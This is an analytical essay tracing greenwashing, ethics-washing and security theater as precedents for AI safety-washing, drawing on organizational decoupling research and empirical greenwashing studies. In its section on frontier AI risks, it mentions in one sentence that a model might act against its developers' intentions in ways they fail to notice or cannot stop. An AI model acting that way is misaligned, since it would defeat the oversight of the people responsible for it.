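# Greenwashing, Ethics-Washing and Security Theater as Precedents for AI Safety-Washing

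## What greenwashing, ethics-washing, security theater and safety-washing mean

Greenwashing, ethics-washing, security theater and safety-washing all describe ways an organization can appear more responsible than it is. Greenwashing is communication that makes a firm or product seem better for the environment than it is. Ethics-washing means using ethics principles, boards or teams to look responsible without letting them constrain decisions. Security theater means measures that make people feel safer but do little to protect them. Safety-washing, the newest term, means misleading people about how safe an AI system is or how much its developer prioritizes safety. Critics had examined the conduct of oil, tobacco and chemical companies for decades before AI developers faced similar charges, and that older record may help outsiders judge how much to trust an AI company's promises.

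Adam Scholl's *Safetywashing* (2022), a short post on the forum LessWrong, begins with a butterfly preserve in southern California that the oil company Chevron owns. By Scholl's account, Chevron spends little on the preserve's upkeep and many millions on television advertisements that present it as proof that the company cares for the environment. But critics can exaggerate too, and Scholl doubted the story in a footnote. It seemed to come from *The Corporate Planet*, a book unfriendly to Chevron, as its title suggests. Scholl confirmed that the preserve and the advertisements exist and found the numbers plausible, but cautioned that the claim might still be misleading. Joshua Karliner, who founded the campaign group CorpWatch, wrote the book, and Sierra Club Books published it in 1997, according to CorpWatch's web page *The Corporate Planet*.

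The butterflies on the preserve did rather well for a time. The United States listed the species, the El Segundo blue, as endangered in 1976. Chevron's fact sheet, *El Segundo Blue Butterfly*, describes a fence, a hired entomologist and more than 15,000 transplanted buckwheat plants, on which the insect depends. *El Segundo blue*, from the environmental group Center for Biological Diversity, reports that the site's population rose from about 400 in 1986 to between 5,000 and 7,000 in 1996, and links the increase to intensive management. It also estimates that the dunes once held some 750,000 butterflies a year. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *5-Year Review El Segundo Blue Butterfly* (2021) puts the preserve at 1.3 acres, with counts that range from dozens to a few thousand, and keeps the species on the endangered list.

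Chevron did some good on a very small piece of land. In E Magazine's *Perception is Reality*, Hal Dash, who ran a Los Angeles public relations firm with oil clients, defended green advertising by arguing that environmentalists attack companies so often that the companies have to tell the public what good they do. That is a fair reason to advertise a preserve, but it does little to justify presenting an acre or two as representative of an oil company's environmental record.

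### Where the words came from

The American environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined "greenwash" in a 1986 essay about hotel notices asking guests to reuse their towels, according to Scientific American's *Corporations Should Mean What They Say on Sustainability*. Oh's *Scrubbing out the greenwash* traces the idea to a resort in Fiji that made this request "to help the environment" while it expanded fast and with little regard for its surroundings. Reusing towels also cut the resort's laundry bill. Sostenible's *Greenwashing*, an article in Catalan, reports that Westerveld visited the resort in 1983, when he was a biology student doing research in Fiji, and that the writer Jerry Mander had called oil companies' image advertising "ecopornography" in 1972. An Investopedia passage quoted in Lizka Vaintrob's *Beware safety-washing* (2023) dates the word "greenwashing" to the 1960s, but it names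 no author or text, and the 1986 essay is the better-attested source. O'Reilly's *The Business Book* records that by 1990 a quarter of new household products in the United States came with claims such as "recyclable" or "ozone friendly", and that "greenwash" entered the Oxford English Dictionary in 1999.

"Security theater" comes from the security technologist Bruce Schneier. Popik, in *Security Theater*, a web entry on the phrase's history, reproduces the passage from Schneier's book *Beyond Fear* (2003), which describes countermeasures that "provide the feeling of security instead of the reality". Arguments over airport screening made the phrase popular. Schneier (2009), in *Beyond Security Theater*, defined the term differently, reserving it for measures that do nothing at all to improve security. His example was guards checking photo identification in office lobbies, since nobody has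 explained how these checks improve security.

Two years earlier, Schneier (2007), in *In Praise of Security Theater*, had used a looser definition and taken a more favorable view. He counted as theater anything designed primarily to make people feel secure, and defended some of it. One hospital had put radio tags on newborn babies so that an alarm would sound if anyone carried one out of the maternity ward. Abductors had taken about 233 babies in the United States in 22 years. With some four million births a year, that was one baby in 375,000, while one in 145 died in infancy. Schneier concluded that the tags served mainly to calm mothers, and that this was worth the small cost because the mothers' fear far exceeded the danger. By this reasoning, theater helps when people feel less safe than they are but does harm when they feel safer than they are, so nobody can justify a reassuring measure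 without first knowing the size of the risk.

The term "ethics-washing" entered the debate on AI in 2018, as an accusation that ethics was being used to avoid regulation. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credited the word to a talk that Chris Marsden gave in Cambridge that May. Wagner argued that governments unable or unwilling to regulate were treating "ethics" as the easy alternative, making it the new self-regulation (rules an industry sets and enforces on its own members). Wagner recalled a conference panel on which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team stressed how ethically the company behaved, while blaming the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis.

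The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made the charge of ethics-washing as a member of the expert group that wrote the European Union's AI ethics guidelines. Of the group's 52 members, 23 came from companies and only four were philosophers. In slides shown in March 2019, Metzinger (2019) defined ethics-washing as organizing ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace policy-making and regulation, and complained that the guidelines no longer contained any non-negotiable red lines. The next month he accused technology firms of funding university research for the same purpose, as Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019) reported. In extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he described the guidelines as a compromise he was not proud of, but also as the best in the world on the subject.

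Critics brought the charge of ethics-washing again that spring over Google's outside ethics council, which lasted nine days. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, used "ethics bashing" to name the opposite error, in which critics dismiss ethics itself as a cover for corporate interests. Harcourt (2026), in *Expert Comment*, assumes that most people now know the term "ethics-washing" and likens the practice to a clean bill of health from a dishonest doctor.

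Scholl proposed the term "safetywashing" in a blog post. AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, was attracting money and attention, and Scholl expected that more people would benefit from overstating how alignment-friendly their projects were. Scholl's only example was a start-up that planned to train models to operate every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl had read only the start-up's website and acknowledged that there might be more to the plan.

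Vaintrob wrote a similar post a few months later and found Scholl's only after drafting it. Her post lists ways a company can safety-wash. It can pick whichever idea of safety suits it, say "safety" when it means that a chatbot is polite and unbiased, or build a safety team, show it to journalists and give it little power. The term may be older than both posts. A commenter under Scholl's post recalled hearing "safety-washing" often while working on AI ethics in 2018, mostly on Twitter and perhaps in Slack chats. Scholl had searched for the word before writing and found little, as one would expect if people had used it mainly in conversation. The word is easy to coin, so several people could have come up with it independently.

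A 2024 research paper, also titled *Safetywashing*, uses the word more narrowly, to mean advertising a gain in general ability as a gain in safety. Scores on many safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) rise as models become more capable. A developer can therefore train a larger model, get a higher safety score, and announce progress on safety without having done any work aimed at improving safety.

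### Lies, misleading truths, failures and oversold benefits

People often use these words without distinguishing between four things, and the towel sign can be any of them: a lie, a true but misleading statement, a sincere effort that fails, or a modest benefit that someone oversells.

If the housekeepers wash every towel regardless and the manager knows it, the sign is a lie. If the hotel does wash less, but hopes guests will conclude that it looks after the island it is building on, every word on the sign is true and the guests still leave with a false belief. In another hotel, the manager wants to save water, but the housekeepers change the towels out of habit. That effort has failed, but nobody has deceived anyone until the manager finds out and leaves the sign up. A fourth hotel saves a little water and prints a brochure about its green philosophy, with the towels as its main evidence.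 The benefit is real but too small to support the claim.

These cases require different evidence. Staff wash the towels in both hotels, so a guest cannot distinguish the lie from the honest failure without a record of what the manager knew. To show that a true statement misleads, a critic needs to find out what readers conclude from it, and to show overselling, the critic needs to know the size of the benefit. In the butterfly case, the critic needs to know how much Chevron spent on the preserve and on the advertisements, but Scholl's post gives only "little" for the first and "many millions" for the second.

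One act can also do good and mislead at the same time. Scholl guesses, without measurements, that hotel towel signs help the environment slightly. He adds that some hoteliers surely care about the environment, though hotels might care less if water and power were cheaper. Vaintrob notes that some people come to think reusing towels matters more than avoiding harmful products. *Consequences of "greenwashing"* (2015), a quasi-experimental study of hotel guests, tested whether guests who detect an ulterior motive grow sceptical of the hotel's environmental claims and become less willing to reuse their linen. If so, overselling would reduce the signs' small benefit.

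The definitions disagree most about motive. Westerveld complained partly that hotels presented a cost saving as a good deed, and Metzinger's definition requires a purpose, since the debates must take place *in order to* delay regulation. But a hotel that uses less water to save money still saves water, and outsiders can seldom tell what an organization's purpose is. The title of a 2025 article in the Canadian Journal of Philosophy, *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, refers to this difficulty. It is usually easier to compare what an organization led people to believe with what it did, and to treat bad intent as a further charge that needs its own proof.

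### Frontier AI companies and safety frameworks

A frontier AI company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, develops the most capable general AI models. A single general model can write, program, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Few companies build such models because the computing power is so expensive. These companies compete for customers and investors, and they keep many details of training and internal testing private, so outsiders who want to know how safe a model is depend heavily on what its developer publishes.

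These companies say they guard against catastrophic risks, meaning harm on the scale of mass deaths or worse. A model might help a person with little training make a biological weapon, or help attackers break into the computers that run a power grid. It might also act against its developers' intentions in ways they fail to notice or cannot stop, which people in the field call loss of control. People disagree widely about how likely any of this is.

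A safety framework is a frontier AI company's published policy on testing its models for dangerous abilities and on what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three have since revised them. Broadly, the company describes an ability that would worry it, such as giving a novice real help with a pathogen, and tests its models for signs of that ability. It ties the result to safeguards, such as filters that block certain answers or tighter protection against theft of the model. The company mostly writes the framework, runs the tests and judges whether it has met its own terms itself. A framework could be any of the things the towel sign could be, or it could be a policy that the company follows and that lowers the danger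 about as much as the company claims.

### What makes a precedent informative

Companies use AI safety frameworks, like hotel signs asking guests to reuse towels, to tell the public that they are behaving responsibly. A hospital does the same when it posts its hand-washing rules in the corridor, and those rules may save lives, so the resemblance doesn't show whether a framework is safety-washing. An older case tells us something about AI companies to the extent that the causes of the earlier conduct are also present today.

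Vaintrob argues that being safe is hard and may be expensive, so a company that can win public approval with the label alone has less reason to pay for the substance. Schneier, writing about politicians after terrorist attacks, adds that frightened people want to see their leaders act, while the measures that work best, such as patient intelligence work, are largely invisible and win no votes. Together, these arguments suggest looking for three causes: an audience that rewards the appearance of care, real care that is hard or expensive, and no easy way for the audience to tell the two apart. The comparison is weaker where one of these is missing. A company that an accident would ruin has a reason to be cautious that a hotel making environmental claims about its towels does not.

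Anyone who studies only famous scandals will conclude that corporate promises are hollow, because those cases became famous for their hollow promises. A fair test must also include industries that kept their promises and explain what made them do so.

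## How stated policy comes apart from practice

Researchers who study organizations use "decoupling" for two gaps. In policy-practice decoupling, an organization adopts a policy but does not carry it out. In means-ends decoupling, it carries out the policy, but the policy does not achieve its stated purpose. Most of the research concerns policy-practice decoupling, and much of it builds on a 1977 essay by two Stanford sociologists.

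### Why organizations adopt rules they do not follow

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why organizations kept adding departments, job titles and written procedures if these did not coordinate the work. Sociologists had long explained such structures as tools for coordinating complicated work, but researchers who looked inside organizations kept finding broken rules, decisions that nobody had put into effect, and inspections too vague to control anything.

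Meyer and Rowan looked outside the organization for an explanation. Laws, courts, professions and public opinion determine what a responsible organization is expected to have, such as certain departments in a hospital or a safety program in a large company. They call these shared beliefs "myths", meaning that people take them for granted whether or not anyone has shown that the structures work.

Outsiders see an organization that adopts the expected structure as legitimate. They ask it fewer questions, and it gets loans and investment more easily. Without the structure, it looks negligent. For example, a company needs No Smoking signs to avoid a charge of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces the rule, and in the extreme case the state may close a building that lacks them. Companies also commission economic forecasts that perhaps nobody reads or believes. The forecasts reassure investors,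 and if a plan fails, managers can show that they followed a prudent procedure.

An organization runs into difficulties when it tries to do what its structure prescribes. General rules fit particular cases badly, as when a conventional treatment makes little sense for a given patient, and rules from different sources contradict each other. Meyer and Rowan consider four responses and find a drawback in each. An organization that defies the rules loses support. One that follows them rigidly and cuts off outside relations soon disappoints the people who depend on it. One that admits its structure does not suit the work destroys the legitimacy the structure was meant to earn, and one that promises reform concedes that its present structure is wrong.

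Organizations keep their formal structure without making the work follow it. Managers leave practical matters to professionals, set vague goals, and avoid collecting figures that would reveal results. Inspections become a formality, because thorough ones would document the gap between policy and practice. Accreditors, trustees and government agencies cooperate by taking credentials at face value, which is more comfortable than checking.

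In this account, an organization's practice can differ from its stated policy without anyone lying. Meyer and Rowan write that the confidence such ceremonies create is "in no way fraudulent", because staff who keep up appearances also commit themselves to making things work in practice. They take no position on whether loosely run organizations serve society well. An unenforced No Smoking sign may protect only the landlord, while a teacher who ignores an unsuitable curriculum may help the pupils.

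The theory also suggests that the gaps between policy and practice will be widest where outsiders can least judge results, because an organization's survival then depends more on having the right structure. Customers can inspect a car, and a court can condemn a defective one, so a carmaker's success depends partly on its cars. What a school has done for a graduate is much harder to judge, and schools rely on certificates instead.

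### Pay plans and share buybacks

Meyer and Rowan supported their argument with examples. It is difficult to test on many organizations because few of them record their own failures to act. James Westphal and Edward Zajac found a setting where both the promise and the practice were recorded. From the 1970s onward, large American companies adopted long-term incentive plans, which pay executives for meeting profit targets over several years. Investors wanted chief executives' pay to depend more on results. But a board can adopt a plan and never grant awards under it, which leaves the plan with no effect.

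Westphal and Zajac (1994), in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, studied 570 of the largest American corporations over two decades. A substantial number adopted long-term incentive plans for their chief executives but made little or no use of them, especially where the chief executive was powerful or the company had performed poorly. Early adopters were more likely to use their plans, while later ones seemed more interested in legitimacy. Meyer and Rowan's theory would predict this order, because once a plan has become the mark of a well-run company, even a board with no use for one may be worse off without it.

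A later study, *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (Westphal and Zajac, 1998), examined how investors responded, using ten years of data on 408 companies. These companies adopted 197 new plans between 1985 and 1991, but in 102 cases the company never announced any awards. Over the day a company mailed news of its plan to shareholders and the day before, share returns averaged 1.85 percentage points above expected returns for companies that used their plans and 2.13 points above for those that did not. Both groups were still ahead more than a year later.

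The wording of the announcement mattered more than the awards. Over the same two days, companies with unused plans gained 2.83% if they said the plan would align executives' interests with shareholders', and 1.37% if they did not. The broad pattern is more reliable than the exact figures, because some of the printed averages are inconsistent. For the month-long window, 44 used plans averaging 2.19% and 51 averaging 0.73% should have a combined average of about 1.4%, but the paper reports 0.86%.

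Investors could have seen from the first day that a plan was not being used, because every company that made awards announced them along with the plan. Westphal and Zajac do not assume that investors knew what the missing awards meant. Alternatively, the plans may have been worth little even when companies used them, and investors may have been rewarding a board that seemed to listen. In either case, adopting the plan was enough to raise the share price, and using it did not raise it further.

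The same study found that incentive plans held back other reforms. Large investors were pressing companies to separate the jobs of chief executive and board chair, and to appoint more outside directors. Companies that had recently adopted an incentive plan were less likely to do either. The study's coefficients imply that an unused plan lowered the odds of separating the two jobs in a given year by about 56%, and a used plan by about 66%.

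A real reform deterred further reform at least as much as an empty one did. But only shareholders of companies that used their plans got a safeguard in exchange for the one they missed. The study controlled for how much power the board already had, among other things, but boards that meant to resist reform anyway may also have been quicker to adopt a plan.

*Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) examined share buyback plans adopted from 1985 to 1991 at 412 large and medium-sized companies, and followed each plan for five years. A buyback gives cash to shareholders, and a company's share price usually rises when it announces a plan. But the plan sets no date, and the company may buy few shares or none. In an average year, companies in the study bought only 9% of the shares still available under their plans.

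Companies bought back less stock when the chief executive had more power over the board. Westphal and Zajac measured that power by combining how long the chief executive had served relative to the directors, the share of directors who had joined later, whether the chief executive also chaired the board, and how much stock the directors owned. The effect was small. When the chief executive's power was one standard deviation above average, yearly purchases were about 0.4 percentage points lower, against an average of 9%.

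The habit also seemed to spread. Companies bought back less stock if they shared directors with companies that had failed to carry out their own buybacks or incentive plans, and even less if they had once neglected an incentive plan themselves. Expert shareholders did not prevent this, as companies tended to buy back less when pension funds, banks and other institutions owned more of their stock.

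Meyer and Rowan described organizations protecting their work from rules that did not fit it. Westphal and Zajac identify a person who benefits. A chief executive who leaves a pay plan unused avoids some risk, and one who doesn't carry out a promised buyback keeps control of the cash. Both promises concern money owed to shareholders, who have good reason to check whether they are kept. Studies of environmental disclosure examine the same gap between policy and practice where the people harmed may own no shares.

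### When a company keeps its promise and the harm continues

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that attention to unexecuted policies has hidden a more common and more consequential problem, in which organizations carry out policies in areas where nobody can readily tell whether the activity produces the intended result. They attribute this to growing demands for accountability, which put organizations under pressure to do what their policies say. Bromley and Powell expect such organizations to become more complex internally, to reform themselves perpetually, and often to divert resources from their main goals.

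Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, a study of voluntary sustainability standards, adds that this happens mostly in "opaque" fields, where practices, causes and results are hard to understand and chart. Haack and Schoeneborn (2014) ask in the title of their reply, *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, whether the word has drifted too far from its origins. Yet the idea was already present in 1977, when Meyer and Rowan observed that a sick worker must see a doctor who uses accepted procedures, and that whether the treatment works matters less.

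Imagine a company that owns a dam and promises that an engineer will walk along it every month, look for cracks and file a report. The company keeps this promise for ten years, and an auditor finds all 120 reports in order. But the danger is water seeping through the foundations, which the engineer can't see from the top of the dam, so the inspections leave the people downstream no safer.

The company has not lied about what it does. If it sincerely believed the inspection walks would catch the danger, it is like the hotel manager whose housekeepers kept changing the towels out of habit. But if one of its own engineers had warned about seepage and it kept advertising the dam as safe, it deserves the same blame as a company that skipped the inspections and claimed to have done them.

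A company that faithfully carries out useless inspections may be even more dangerous to the people downstream than one that skips them. A journalist can expose skipped inspections by asking for the reports, but exposing useless ones takes someone who understands how dams fail. Results help little, because most dams stand in most years whatever their owners do. Stricter enforcement, the usual remedy for a broken promise, would only produce more of the same inspections. Wijen's subtitle includes the phrase "trading off compliance and achievement", and one way this could happen at the dam is that following a rule precise enough for an auditor to check may leave the engineer little time to investigate anything else.

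The faithful company's one advantage is that it already has an engineer, a budget and a habit of doing what it says. If someone shows that seepage is the danger, it can install instruments and expect its staff to read them, whereas a company that never sent anyone would have to put all of that in place first.

Outsiders therefore need to know both whether a company did what it promised and whether doing so reduced the harm. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) recommends that researchers also study the effects of companies' social and environmental programs, since they have often studied only whether companies carry them out. A frontier AI company could run every test in its safety framework and still miss a dangerous ability because the tests couldn't detect it.

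### How an empty policy becomes real

A policy adopted for show can later become practice. András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) followed a government agency in a post-Communist country that had adopted a formal policy to satisfy outsiders while it went on working in the old way. To keep up the appearance, the agency hired people who could handle the new policy. These recruits believed in the policy and began to apply it in earnest as their influence grew, so the agency's practice moved closer to its stated policy.

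Meyer and Rowan help explain how such people gain influence. They note that new departments try to establish themselves as professions, with their own training and rules, and that a unit's power within an organization rises when outsiders value it. A safety team that managers set up to show outsiders may therefore gain allies whom the managers cannot easily ignore. Tilcsik's study covers only one agency, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. It presumably happens less often where managers can dismiss the believers or keep them away from decisions.

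A policy adopted for show may still do no good once someone starts following it. Suppose a dam company copied its inspection rule from other companies because insurers liked to see one, and for years had a clerk fill in the forms. Then it hires a conscientious engineer, who reads the rule and starts walking the dam. The company now keeps its promise, though no manager decided that it should. But because the rule was there for the insurers, nobody had asked whether walking the dam was the right check, and water continues to seep. If the engineer cares mainly about the procedure, the company's practice will match its policy without solving the problem. An engineer who cares about the dam may wonder about the foundations and ask for instruments to check them.

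A gap between policy and practice can also open without anyone intending it. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational companies, and found that companies under identical pressures separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination across the company, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unintended.

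### Judging a policy before the outcome is known

One objection to this whole line of research is that critics tend to call a policy "symbolic" only after it has come to nothing, when they may be mistaking bad luck or slow progress for pretense. Every policy is unexecuted on the day an organization adopts it, and some are carried out only later. At the agency Tilcsik studied, an empty ritual eventually became a working reform.

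Westphal and Zajac answer a version of this objection in their work on buybacks. They grant that a company may drop a buyback because of a lawsuit, a price war or an unexpected research project. But such events should affect companies with strong and weak chief executives about equally, so they cannot easily explain why companies with strong chief executives bought back less stock. This is a good answer for hundreds of companies together, but it does not tell an investor whether a particular company was pretending or ran into trouble. A small average effect is especially poor evidence about a single case.

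The objection applies less to the incentive plans. A plan counted as symbolic if the company announced no awards under it, and a reader could apply that test on the day the plan appeared, without guessing at motives or waiting for the company's results. The same approach works for other promises if someone writes down at the start what carrying out the policy would involve, by what date, and what change in the harm would count as success. A buyback plan with no date doesn't meet this standard, even if the board is sincere, because no delay can show that the company has broken its promise.

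## What drives firms to greenwash

People who live near a factory, or who buy a detergent because of its green label, often know only what the company chooses to tell them, whereas shareholders can check a company's accounts to see whether it carried out a promised buyback.

*The Drivers of Greenwashing* (Delmas and Burbano, 2011) defines greenwashing as poor environmental performance combined with positive communication about that performance. It distinguishes greenwashing firms from three other types: "vocal green" firms, which perform well and advertise it; "silent green" firms, which perform well but don't mention it; and "silent brown" firms, which perform badly and keep quiet.

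A company can become a greenwasher if its environmental performance worsens while it keeps advertising itself as green, or if it already performs poorly and starts advertising itself as green. Delmas and Burbano concentrate on the second case because a company can change its advertisements much faster than its factories. They treat performance as fixed and ask what leads a poor performer to start making green claims.

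### Pressures on the company and its managers

Delmas and Burbano sort the drivers into external, organizational and individual ones. The external drivers include customers and investors who prefer green companies, and competitors who already make green claims. The bank UBS, for example, adopted a more progressive climate policy after an internal report showed that it lagged behind its rivals in making public commitments.

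Delmas and Burbano consider weak regulation the most important driver. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive advertising of products and services, but no federal rule covered claims about a company's environmental record as a whole. The FTC brought 37 environmental cases between 1990 and 2000, then none until 2009, when it brought five. A company that lost such a case first received an order to stop. If it continued, the penalty could be a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison for an individual.

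The small number of cases probably doesn't mean that there was little to prosecute, since the marketing firm TerraChoice found fault with over 95% of the green products it surveyed in 2008 and 2009. But TerraChoice counted vague wording and missing proof as well as false claims, so its figure doesn't measure how many companies broke the law.

Companies also had trouble knowing what the law required. In 2009 the FTC charged Kmart with falsely calling its disposable plates biodegradable. The plates may have broken down in compost, but most household waste goes to landfills and incinerators, where they would not. The FTC conceded that by this standard even a fruit or vegetable might not count as biodegradable.

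The organizational drivers include pay schemes that reward marketing staff for the number of green messages they produce. A marketing department that rarely talks to the engineers may also overstate a product's benefits by mistake. In a large, old company, a chief executive may sincerely announce a change long before the rest of the company can carry it out.

At the individual level, a manager may make green claims now, intending to pay for the cleanup later, and then put the cleanup off again. Managers may also be too optimistic about getting away with greenwashing. In one survey of new entrepreneurs, 80% put their own chances of success at 70% or better, but respondents on average gave businesses like theirs a 59% chance. Delmas and Burbano infer, without having tested it, that managers who make green claims are prone to the same errors.

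### Why heavier penalties can produce silence

Lyon and Maxwell (2011) noticed in *Greenwash* that activists often attack companies that claim to be green more fiercely than those that don't. At the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg, activists denounced BP, which publicized its efforts against global warming, but paid less attention to Exxon, long one of the loudest skeptics about climate change. Lyon and Maxwell treat greenwashing as selective disclosure, in which a company publishes good news about its record and withholds the bad. They built a mathematical model of how companies would respond if activists punished this.

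The company in the model has two activities, which we can call factories, and each is either clean or dirty. Investors know how likely a factory is to be clean, but not whether either one is. By the time of the report, the manager may have measured both factories, one, or neither. The manager wants a high share price and can withhold results, but can't lie about them because outsiders can verify anything the company publishes.

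Withholding works because investors can't tell whether the manager is hiding a dirty factory or has not measured it. If they knew the manager had measured everything, they would take any gap in the report as bad news.

An activist investigates when the company reports one clean factory and leaves out the other. The activist may find proof that the manager hid a dirty factory and run a campaign that costs the company money. The activist punishes neither pollution nor silence, so a manager who has only bad news risks nothing by keeping quiet. The threat matters only to a manager who knows that one factory is clean and the other is dirty.

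Here is an example with invented numbers. Investors value a clean factory at $10 million and a dirty one at nothing, and a manager has a 50% chance of having measured each factory. At Company A, 90% of factories are clean, and at Company B, 30% are. Each manager finds one clean factory and one dirty one. The table gives each company's value in millions of dollars, first without a penalty and then with a 50% chance that greenwashing leads to a campaign costing the company $10 million.

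| What the manager reports | A, no penalty | A, with penalty | B, no penalty | B, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both factories | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Only the clean one | 18.2 | 14 | 11.8 | 8 |
| Neither | 16.4 | 15.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Without a penalty, both companies greenwash by reporting their good factory and hiding the bad one. An expected penalty of $5 million lowers the value of greenwashing by slightly less than that, because investors trust a lone good report more once they expect companies to stop cheating. Company B now reports both factories, since investors would assume the worst if it reported neither. Company A now reports neither, so the public learns less about it than before. Investors already assume that A's factories are clean, so it would gain little by reporting the good one and lose a lot by admitting to the bad one.

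The result depends on how much investors think the manager knows. If they thought A's manager had a 95% chance of having measured each factory, silence would be worth only about $6 million, and a penalty large enough to stop the greenwashing would make A report both. Lyon and Maxwell therefore see a case for public policy that encourages companies to adopt environmental management systems, which are internal procedures for tracking their impacts. Companies in the model have no reason to adopt one on their own, because they could no longer use ignorance as an excuse for silence.

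This simplified model assumes that companies cannot clean up a factory and that the activist follows a fixed rule instead of choosing targets. But some evidence fits it. Lyon and Maxwell cite a study which found that major oil companies, on average, doubled the space their annual reports gave to environmental issues after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska in 1989. The model would predict this for risky companies under closer scrutiny, although the longer sections were not necessarily more honest.

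### Measuring what companies leave out

A company may release dozens of pollutants, and it matters which ones it leaves out of its reports. *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (Marquis, Toffel and Zhou, 2016) studied 4,750 public companies headquartered in 45 countries, using data from 2004 to 2007. According to an earlier draft by Marquis and Toffel, they measured selective disclosure using two ratios from Trucost, a firm that estimates the cost of companies' environmental damage. The first is the share of relevant environmental indicators, such as emissions of a particular pollutant, for which the company publishes figures. The second is the share of the company's total environmental damage that the disclosed indicators cover. The score is the first ratio minus the second.

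Their example is a railroad that produces 27 pollutants and publishes figures for 22 of them, or 81%. Those 22 cause only 51% of its environmental damage, so its score is 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30. The five pollutants it leaves out do almost half the harm, which makes the railroad seem more open than it is. A score can also be negative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cement maker publishes only its greenhouse gas emissions, which are one indicator out of 20 but account for 70% of its damage. It leaves out 19 indicators but publishes the most damaging one, so it scores 0.05 − 0.70 = −0.65.

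The study found that companies that did more environmental damage disclosed less selectively. In the draft, a company whose environmental performance was one standard deviation worse scored about 0.10 lower on selective disclosure, nearly half a standard deviation of that score. Companies listed on a foreign stock exchange also scored lower, averaging −0.106 against −0.051 for the rest. Both averages are below zero, so the indicators companies published tended to cover more than their share of the damage.

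In *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure*, Marquis, Toffel and Zhou attribute the main result to scrutiny. They explain that a heavy polluter may have more to gain from greenwashing, but regulators and activists watch it more closely. The comparison between countries supports this explanation. Having more environmental groups per person or stronger civil liberties made no detectable difference to how selectively companies in general disclosed, but heavy polluters disclosed even less selectively in countries that had either.

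Two features of the study call for caution. First, a company that publishes nothing scores zero, the same as one that publishes everything, so the score cannot detect the kind of silence that Lyon and Maxwell predict. Marquis and Toffel repeated the analysis without the silent companies and got nearly the same results. Second, Trucost estimated damage largely from how much each company earned in each industry. A "damaging" company in this study is therefore one that does a lot of business in dirty industries, and it may be no worse than its direct competitors. Greenhouse gases cause most of the harm in some of those industries, so a company there can get a low score by publishing only its greenhouse gas figure. The study controlled for company size and broad industry, but some of this effect may remain. The effect would not easily explain why the pattern is stronger where there are more activists.

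### The American greenhouse gas registry

Under a 1992 law, the United States government ran a voluntary registry where companies could report cuts in their greenhouse gas emissions. By 1999, one hundred power companies had reported reductions from more than 450 projects, according to the environmental group NRDC, but the industry's carbon dioxide emissions were 20.3% higher than in 1990.

The rules let a company report a reduction while its total emissions rose. It could report on its whole business or only on chosen projects, and it could choose among baselines, including a hypothetical one. In an invented example, a utility refits one power plant and saves a million tons of carbon dioxide a year, but runs its other plants harder and adds three million. It could report a reduction of one million tons in a year when its emissions rose by two million.

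*Strategic environmental disclosure* (Kim and Lyon, 2011) compared what electric utilities reported to a voluntary registry with what they emitted, using the detailed data on fuel burned that utilities had to give a federal regulator. Between 1995 and 2003, participants as a group reported reductions while their emissions rose, and utilities that stayed out of the registry reduced their emissions. *Power companies turn on the greenwash* (2007), a University of Michigan press release about an earlier version of the study, adds that 323 of the 550 reports came from companies whose emissions had gone up. Lyon said in the release that the companies were not lying but taking advantage of lax rules.

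Participants tended to be large utilities with growing demand, which may explain much of the rise in their emissions. Joining the registry had no significant effect on how their carbon intensity changed. But anyone who relied on the registry would have thought these companies' emissions were falling.

Kim and Lyon (2014) found in *Greenwash vs. Brownwash*, a later paper on the same registry, that many participants understated their reductions. They argue that a growing utility exaggerates its reductions because it needs permits and the goodwill of regulators, and that a utility with low profits in a deregulated market understates them because it worries more about shareholders, who may suspect managers of wasting money on the environment. Outside scrutiny weakened the effects of both growth and profits on what utilities reported.

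### Weak rules and watchful critics

The registry supports Delmas and Burbano's view that weak rules encourage greenwashing. Weak rules can tempt every company while critics watch only some of them. This may explain why the most damaging companies disclosed less selectively, even though they have the most to hide. A notorious polluter may publish its worst figures because it expects someone to check.

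The studies also differ in what they count as greenwashing. Delmas and Burbano define it so that only a poor performer can do it. Marquis and colleagues measure how selectively companies disclose, so a fairly clean company that leaves out its one bad figure may count as more selective than a dirty company that publishes everything. Lyon and Maxwell's model suggests that when penalties are modest, companies with poor prospects report fully, those with excellent prospects stay silent, and those in between greenwash. If that is right, critics who look only at the worst polluters will miss much of the greenwashing.

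Kim and Lyon's 2011 paper also offers some support for the role of scrutiny. Utilities under pressure from environmental groups were less likely to join the registry, perhaps because those groups saw it as greenwash. This finding is less certain than the emissions comparison because, according to the 2007 press release, participants were more likely to be in states where such groups had many members.

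Companies under scrutiny may not report honestly when outsiders cannot check their figures. Gipper, Sampson and Shi compared companies' reported emissions with the emissions expected from their production and technology. In the four years after a high-profile climate controversy, companies were more likely to report lower emissions than expected. Comparable controversies over social issues or other kinds of pollution had no such effect. The Foster School of Business' *After Climate Scandals, Some Companies Don’t Fix Emissions—They Fix the Numbers* notes that carbon reporting in the United States is largely voluntary. Expected emissions are only an estimate, however, so a company that made real cuts the estimate missed would appear to be underreporting.

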